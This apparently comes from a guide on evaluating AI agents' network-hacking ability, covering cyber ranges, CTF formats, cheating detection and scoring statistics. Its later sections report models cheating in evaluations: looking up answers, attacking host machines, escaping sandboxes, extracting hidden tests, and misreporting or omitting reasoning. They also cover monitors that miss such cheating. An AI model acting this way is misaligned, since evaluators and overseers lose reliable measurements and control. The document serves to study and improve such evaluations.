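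Human professionals need about 20 hours to complete the range, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps was useful because Opus had never finished, and a pass/fail test would have scored it the same as an agent that completed no steps.

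The range had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls The Last Ones "small, weakly defended". Completing it is good evidence that an agent can carry out a long attack on a network nobody is watching. It is weak evidence that the agent can avoid detection, which Ghanem had said a year earlier was probably the first thing he would want to check.

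### Zero Energy

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. The range simulates the network of a fictional research company. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for managing Windows accounts. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that looks for malicious activity on each machine.

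The agent starts on a Linux machine with access to the network but no login details for the network's Windows accounts. Its goal is to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the research section's administrator, which would give it control of that section's Windows systems. AISI told the agents only the goal and did not plant a route to reach it.

It published the results on December 1, 2026.

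| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive as saying the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

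Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

Leaving out a planted route makes a success more impressive, because the agent can't have found a weakness that the author left for it. But it makes a failure harder to interpret, because the task might be impossible. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it couldn't have told whether the model was too weak or the network too secure. The Astra results show that a route existed. AISI acknowledges that Sol might still have found one with more time or better instructions. It is also harder to define steps in advance and give partial credit without a planted route.

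Both Astra models solved every completed run, so they differ only in time and cost. The range is therefore too easy to measure further progress by success rate alone, although 12 successes in 12 attempts don't prove that a model will always succeed.

Building a test and passing it are different jobs, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out in response to some news coverage that compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range. The comparison does show, however, that adding runs costs little compared with building another range, since twelve runs at the median price come to about $2,000.

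### Reading the result under its conditions

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. The results still apply to anyone who steals a model or gets around its safeguards. Thesis9 notes that OpenAI also offers approved security users a version that refuses less often but is still monitored.

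Zero Energy's network had automatic protections, but no person or AI was watching it or responding to alarms. The test still supports the conclusion that the models can take over a network with good preventive security, but it can't show whether they would have got that far against a security team. A median of 15.4 hours would give such a team plenty of time to notice something.

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that skill at attacking networks and skill at evasion can improve separately. On isolated tasks, Sol averaged 94% in simulated network attacks and Astra 100%. In evasion, Sol averaged 51% and Astra 52%.

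However, some real defenders also fail to notice an intrusion. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which testers from the US government's cybersecurity agency gained high-level control of the networks at two organizations. Only one organization's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases can't show how common this is, but networks with no effective response do exist outside the laboratory.

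The setup error, a misconfigured router, let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. AISI says the models effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. So the test shows that they can go from a foothold to full control, but not that they can get in from outside.

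That finding is still important. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges assumed an attacker already had initial access, and an employee who falls for a fake email can provide it. But the designers left the router error by accident, which weakens the claim that the network was secure. Real networks have accidental weaknesses too, though nobody can say how many have one this useful to an attacker. The next version of the range will test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside.

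AISI also made smaller compromises, such as turning off a group of Windows protections that worked poorly with nested virtualization, in which one simulated computer runs inside another. Ghanem had described nesting as a way to make ranges more realistic, since it let AISI run Windows and control the network in detail. The protections included Credential Guard, which makes it harder to steal password hashes from a computer's memory. The goal was a password hash, so turning off Credential Guard could have mattered a great deal if the models looked for the hash in memory, but not if they took it from the central account database, which Credential Guard doesn't protect.

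The software also lacked patches released since September 2026, so the results don't show how the models would do against a fully updated network. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. That gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search, so it is unclear whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack. Internet access was off throughout, unlike in AISI's July tests.

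AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. A model can meet OpenAI's definition by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. However, Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be true if the two organizations mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had many good protections, but also a misconfigured router and some Windows defenses turned off. An evaluator should list the protections that were working instead of just calling a target "hardened".

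A range without defenders can still provide some evidence about detection. The evaluator can record when the first alarm sounds and how much longer the agent needs to reach its goal. If the alarm sounds ten hours before the agent reaches its goal, a competent team would have had a good chance to stop the attack. This test could underestimate the agent's stealth, because an agent that loses nothing by being noticed has no reason to be quiet. The evaluator could then tell the agent that alarms matter and cut off its access for a fixed time after each one, as the iCTF did.

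### Are jeopardy contests obsolete?

Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag (CTF)* that puzzle-based jeopardy contests have become a "solved game" for good AI agents and that evaluators should replace them with attack-defense contests. They work for Alias Robotics, and their paper promotes the company's agent, CAI. Their evidence comes from five jeopardy contests in 2025.

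| Contest | CAI's best place | Final place | Tasks or flags solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 6th | 21st of 163 (1st among AI teams) | 19 of 20 |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 22nd | 859th of 8,129 | 30 of 77 |
| Dragos OT | 1st | 6th of more than 1,200 | 32 of 34 |
| Pointer Overflow | 14th | 21st of 635 | about 73% |
| NeuroGrid, AI teams | 1st | 1st of 155 | 41 of 45 |

CAI's final rankings understate what it could do, because the company stopped it after three hours in the first two contests and halfway through the third. CAI also entered Pointer Overflow seven weeks late. But it never finished first in a contest that included human teams, and in the Dragos contest it had stopped making progress more than three hours before the company paused it. These results show that CAI was fast and capable but had not yet mastered the contests.

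The claim that CAI was 20 times as fast as human teams is wrong. It is based on NeuroGrid, where CAI reached about 10,500 points in 64 minutes and a competitor called 0ca took more than 24 hours to do the same. But 0ca was competing among the AI teams, so this doesn't compare CAI with human teams.

The point about saturation has become stronger since then, because newer models get perfect scores on some tests, but the format isn't necessarily the cause. One Dragos task worth 400 points required only a search for the word "flag" in a program's text. CAI solved it in under seven minutes, and a harder puzzle would have been a better test. GPT-6 Astra is still far from a perfect score on the newer version of ExploitBench. Models also have plenty of room to improve on Irregular's evasion tasks, even though those tasks are isolated.

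Changing the format doesn't prevent saturation either, as Zero Energy shows. Attack-defense matches can also fail to separate contestants because they end in draws, as about half of the AI matches reported by Alias Robotics researchers did. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the skills needed for attack-defense as "uniquely human, for now", but none of their five contests used that format, and the matches they cite in its favor had no human players.

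Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' best argument against puzzles is that they can't show whether an agent can keep a service running while someone attacks it. That is a good reason to add attack-defense contests, but not to drop puzzles. Anthropic evaluates its models in both puzzle contests and contests with live attackers. Puzzles are easy to repeat and can test one skill at a time, which helps explain why an agent failed on a large cyber range. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues concede that the hardest 5% of puzzles may still be useful.

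### Matching the test to the claim

A test should be only as realistic as its claim requires. A simulated company network adds little if the question is whether an agent can find a memory error. The claim about an alert defender takes the most resources to test, because it requires competent defenders and enough runs to average out differences between them. Exercises such as Locked Shields already have people defending realistic networks, but an evaluator would also need to repeat the same attack against several teams.

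| | "Can find a flaw" | "Can take over an undefended network" | "Can beat an alert defender" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | One program | Many machines, with dead ends | Many machines, with ordinary activity to hide in |
| Software | Invented, or real and recent if the claim is about real products | Real operating systems, with patches and protections listed | The same, plus working monitoring tools |
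| Time | Until more time stops helping | Enough for several days of work | Enough for both sides to respond to each other |
| Defenders | None | None, but automatic protections on | Skilled people or proven AI agents who can remove the attacker |
| Cost of being noticed | None | None, but record every alarm | Loss of access, and failure if the defenders remove the attacker for good |
| Example | ExploitBench | The Last Ones, Zero Energy | A range like Zero Energy with a security team on duty |

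## Reviewing runs and reporting the result

When the last run ends, the evaluator has transcripts and a count of captured flags. That count isn't a result yet, because agents may have captured some of the flags by luck or by cheating.

### Replaying a run

The designers of the Cyber Grand Challenge fixed the starting values, or seeds, of their random number generators so that a replayed round would produce the same scores. According to Price and colleagues, this covered all the random numbers available to programs and attacks. For example, the protected page of memory that attackers tried to leak held new random-looking data each time a program started. Because the organizers knew the seeds, they could recreate the page exactly, so an attack that leaked the right four bytes in the contest would leak them again in a replay.

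Elapsed time was much harder to repeat. The organizers measured it in the final to see how much a team's network filter slowed its services. But small differences in how the operating system scheduled programs or how the network behaved could make two otherwise identical sessions take noticeably different times. The effect was largest for fast programs. If a program normally finishes in 10 milliseconds, a chance delay of 1 millisecond looks like a 10% slowdown, twice what the final allowed. The same delay adds only 0.1% to a program that takes a second.

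The organizers tried counting the filter's processor cycles instead, but on Linux those varied a lot too. They got repeatable times only after moving every component to another operating system, FreeBSD, and tuning it carefully. They advise other organizers to avoid using elapsed time as a metric.

An AI agent's elapsed time includes waiting for the model's servers, which matters if the test has a time limit. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 jeopardy puzzles and stopped each run after 30 minutes or 1,000 steps. Slow servers at one provider could have caused a model to run out of time on a puzzle it would otherwise have solved. It's fairer to limit tokens or steps than time. Elapsed time is still worth reporting when the claim is about how long defenders would have to react.

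An evaluator can save the test environment and restore it later with the same flags and seeds. They can then replay the agent's recorded commands to see whether the attack really worked and whether the checker grades it the same way twice. Measuring how often the agent succeeds requires new runs, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and the agent may take a different route each time.

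Kouremetis and colleagues ran each model once on each puzzle under each of three sets of instructions, which gives a rough estimate of how much chance affects the results. Among pairs of runs without any cheating, the outcome changed between one set of instructions and another 18.9% of the time. They conclude that chance alone can move a model's score by about four puzzles out of 23. Some of the changes may come from the instructions, so the true effect of chance could be smaller. Repeating each run under the same instructions would have separated the effect of chance from that of the instructions.

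### Finding the cheats

AISI's study of cheating, cited earlier, appeared in July 2026 and covered five models in hacking evaluations. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. A second language model, used as a monitor, read the complete record of each run, including the reasoning and actions, and labeled both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed.

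The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The counts and 95% intervals below are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11–18% |
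| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 6–11% |

GPT-5.4 probably cheats more often than Mythos Preview on these tasks, but neighboring models in the table could easily have ranked in a different order. The intervals also assume that all 475 runs are independent, so if many of them repeated the same few tasks, the real uncertainty is larger.

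AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. This holds only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the runs with cheating and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. A measured rate of 12.6% then implies a true rate of (12.6 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 14.7%. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the true rate is 10.1%, so the measured rate is not a lower bound. Readers can make this correction if the evaluator publishes both error rates.

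Besides looking up solutions and probing the evaluation software, the models attacked systems other than the target, including the machines they ran on. Some tried several methods in one run. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Anthropic's models got around their sandbox restrictions. A reviewer who looks only for web searches would miss more of this behavior in some companies' models than in others.

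The models' own accounts were unreliable partly because they sometimes described a forbidden action accurately but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning wasn't much more reliable. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides at each step how much to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. In one run, Sol wrote about whether using a particular control interface would break the rules, then took a different forbidden action.

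So reviewers have to look at what the agent did. Kouremetis and colleagues did this in four stages:

1. A language model read each transcript and decided whether the agent had cheated.
2. A simple program searched for suspicious text, such as a command to find every file with "flag" in its name, or a web search naming the contest a puzzle came from.
3. Where the two disagreed, the language model looked at the action again in context.
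4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked a sample of the other verdicts.

The researchers added the search program as a second stage after reading several hundred transcripts themselves and finding that the language model often missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The program searches long transcripts as thoroughly as short ones, but it raises false alarms, for example when an agent reads a flag file on the machine it is supposed to attack.

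Automated review may get harder. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models that look for misbehavior, found current ones far from reliable enough for real use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

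AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the live monitoring AISI promised after its July incident is now in place. But a live monitor has to judge each action without knowing what comes next, so someone should still review the complete record.

Reviewers should read every successful run if there are few enough, since only those can inflate the score. They should also read every flagged run and a random sample of the rest. The sample helps estimate the most cheating the monitor could have missed. If reviewers find no cheating in 60 unflagged runs, up to about 6% of the unflagged runs could still contain some.

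### Three scores from the same runs

After finding the cheats, reviewers have to decide how to count them. This decision made one evaluation in June 2026 almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

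Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

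| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Drop the runs | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the pace of progress in METR's original results at one doubling every four months. At that pace, a factor of 24 is about a year and a half of progress.

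The gap is so large partly because only the longest tasks can show where such a capable model starts to fail. Dropping the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of these tasks. The missing data also explains the implausibly high upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models. That was a sensible fallback, but an evaluator who relies on the trend will have trouble noticing the first model that departs from it.

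To see what each method measures in a simpler case, suppose an agent attempts a hacking task 100 times. It solves the task legitimately in 60 runs, gets the flag by cheating in 15 and fails in 25.

| Treatment of the 15 cheats | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 60 of 100 = 60% | How often did the agent solve the task within the rules? |
| Successes | 75 of 100 = 75% | How often did the agent submit the right flag by any route? |
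| Dropped | 60 of 85 = 70.6% | How often did the agent succeed when it didn't cheat? |

Someone who wants to use the agent for work needs the first figure, because results obtained by cheating are useless to them. Criminals don't follow rules, so the second figure can matter to someone worried about them, but only if real targets offer the same shortcut. A company's network, for example, has no published solution for an attacker to find.

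Dropping the 15 runs, as the third figure does, gives the same score as assuming that the agent would have solved 70.6% of them without cheating. That rate is too high if the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, and too low if it cheats because looking up the answer is quicker.

Evaluators also need to say how they count runs in which the agent tried to cheat and still failed. If the agent tried to cheat in 5 of its 25 failures and the evaluator drops those runs as well, the third score rises to 60 of 80, or 75%.

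Results from Kouremetis and colleagues show how misleading all three methods can be. The first three scores in the next table come from runs with no instructions about cheating. The last comes from runs in which the agent was told not to look up the solution or read the flag from the test's own files.

| Model | Cheats fail | Cheats succeed | All runs with cheating dropped | Clean solves when told not to cheat |
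|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 23 (35%) | 19 of 23 (83%) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 23 (9%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 23 (65%) | 19 of 23 (83%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

Opus 4.8 seems to have looked up many answers that it could have worked out. Counting those runs as failures gave it a score of 35%, far below its score when told not to cheat. Dropping the runs was also much too harsh on GPT-5.4, while the choice of counting method mattered less for GPT-5.5. No single counting method recovers an agent's skill from runs in which it cheated, so the evaluator should close the shortcut and run those tasks again. Telling the agent not to cheat is the easiest way to do this, but even under the study's harshest warning, eight of the 22 models passed at least one puzzle by cheating.

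Cheating rates also depend on how a study defines cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when the instructions didn't mention it. But those instructions left the agents free to use web search, so looking up an answer was arguably an unintended solution rather than cheating. The study also counted a search as cheating if it named the puzzle or the contest, even if the agent found nothing. On a larger set of puzzles from the same benchmark, the US standards agency NIST identified only four solutions that older models had taken from the internet. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and methods differed, but a reader who saw only the headline figures would think they did.

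### Errors in the yardstick

METR's time horizon also depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, which is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and found that including this uncertainty widened their intervals by 14%. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. That error would be serious, but much smaller than the factor of 24 that came from the treatment of cheating. The estimated pace of progress, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

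Equal steps in human time don't always mean equal steps in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

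*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update in which METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff judged the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. A task like this has no flag to steal, but its score depends on the judges, so a report should include who they were and how often they agreed.

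### How much twelve successes prove

GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in 12 runs out of 12. The textbook formula for a margin of error gives zero in this case, because no run failed. The Wilson interval, a more cautious method, gives a more believable answer. For n successes in n runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is:

n / (n + 3.84)

With 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end of the confidence interval is 12 / 15.84, or about 76%. A model with a 76% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs about once in every 27 sets of 12. To raise the lower end to 95%, an evaluator would need 73 successes without a failure, which would cost about $12,000 at Astra's median of $168 a run.

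Even 73 successes would show only how the model performs on one network. Zero Energy's router error, for instance, was there in every run, so repeating the runs couldn't show how the model would have done without it. If a model could always take over half of all company networks and never the other half, twelve runs on one network would produce either twelve successes or none, and either result would look conclusive. One run on each of twelve networks would probably produce about six successes, which is much closer to the model's true success rate across networks.

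Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If an evaluator tests k networks with m runs on each, the runs are worth about as much as

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Here ρ measures how alike the results on one network are. It is 0 if runs on the same network are no more alike than runs on different ones, and 1 if every run on a network ends the same way. The table shows four ways to spend 120 runs if ρ is 0.5.

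| Networks | Runs on each | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 40 | 3 | 60 |
| 120 | 1 | 120 |

Zero Energy took AISI five months to build, so building 120 networks like it is impractical. Testers can make variants of one network with much less work by repairing a flaw, moving the agent's starting point or changing which protections are on. The variants will still resemble each other, but testers can use them to check whether a success depended on one lucky opening.

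Very low cheating rates need similar caution. The security company Gray Swan recently tested how often newer models exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test had 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times.

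If that means 125 runs per model, Astra's 0.8% represents a single run, and its 95% interval extends to 4.4%. Astra's true cheating rate may therefore be no lower than Fable's, though both clearly differ from Gemini's. AISI's study used different tasks, so comparing its rates with these doesn't show that cheating has fallen since July.

### What to disclose

METR's report on Sol is unusually open about one thing that most readers wouldn't think to ask. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Every report should include this kind of information, along with the following:

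- The model version, agent software, full instructions, tools and limits on steps, tokens and time. The report should also say whether the developer's safeguards were on.
- The number of different tasks or networks, the number of runs on each, and which tasks have a working reference attack.
- The definition of cheating, with a borderline example, and whether failed attempts count.
- How reviewers looked for cheating, how many transcripts people read, and how often the monitor missed a cheat or raised a false alarm.
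- Separate counts of clean solves, cheated successes, failed attempts to cheat and honest failures, so that readers can calculate whichever score they need.
- Every excluded run and the reason. Kouremetis and colleagues left out 23 runs of Grok 4.20 because in 13 of them it never used a tool. Someone who wants to know how the model performs in practice might have counted those as failures.
- An interval for each main score, and a statement of whether it covers new runs on the same tasks or performance on new tasks.
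- For a test of defense, availability reported separately from security, and the score of an agent that does nothing.
- Faults in the environment, changes made after the runs began, and any contact with outside systems.

Ideally, the evaluator would also publish the transcripts, but they can give away solutions that future models will learn, and in a hacking test they may contain working attacks. Letting a second evaluator read them in private avoids both problems, and that evaluator may find cheating that the first review missed.
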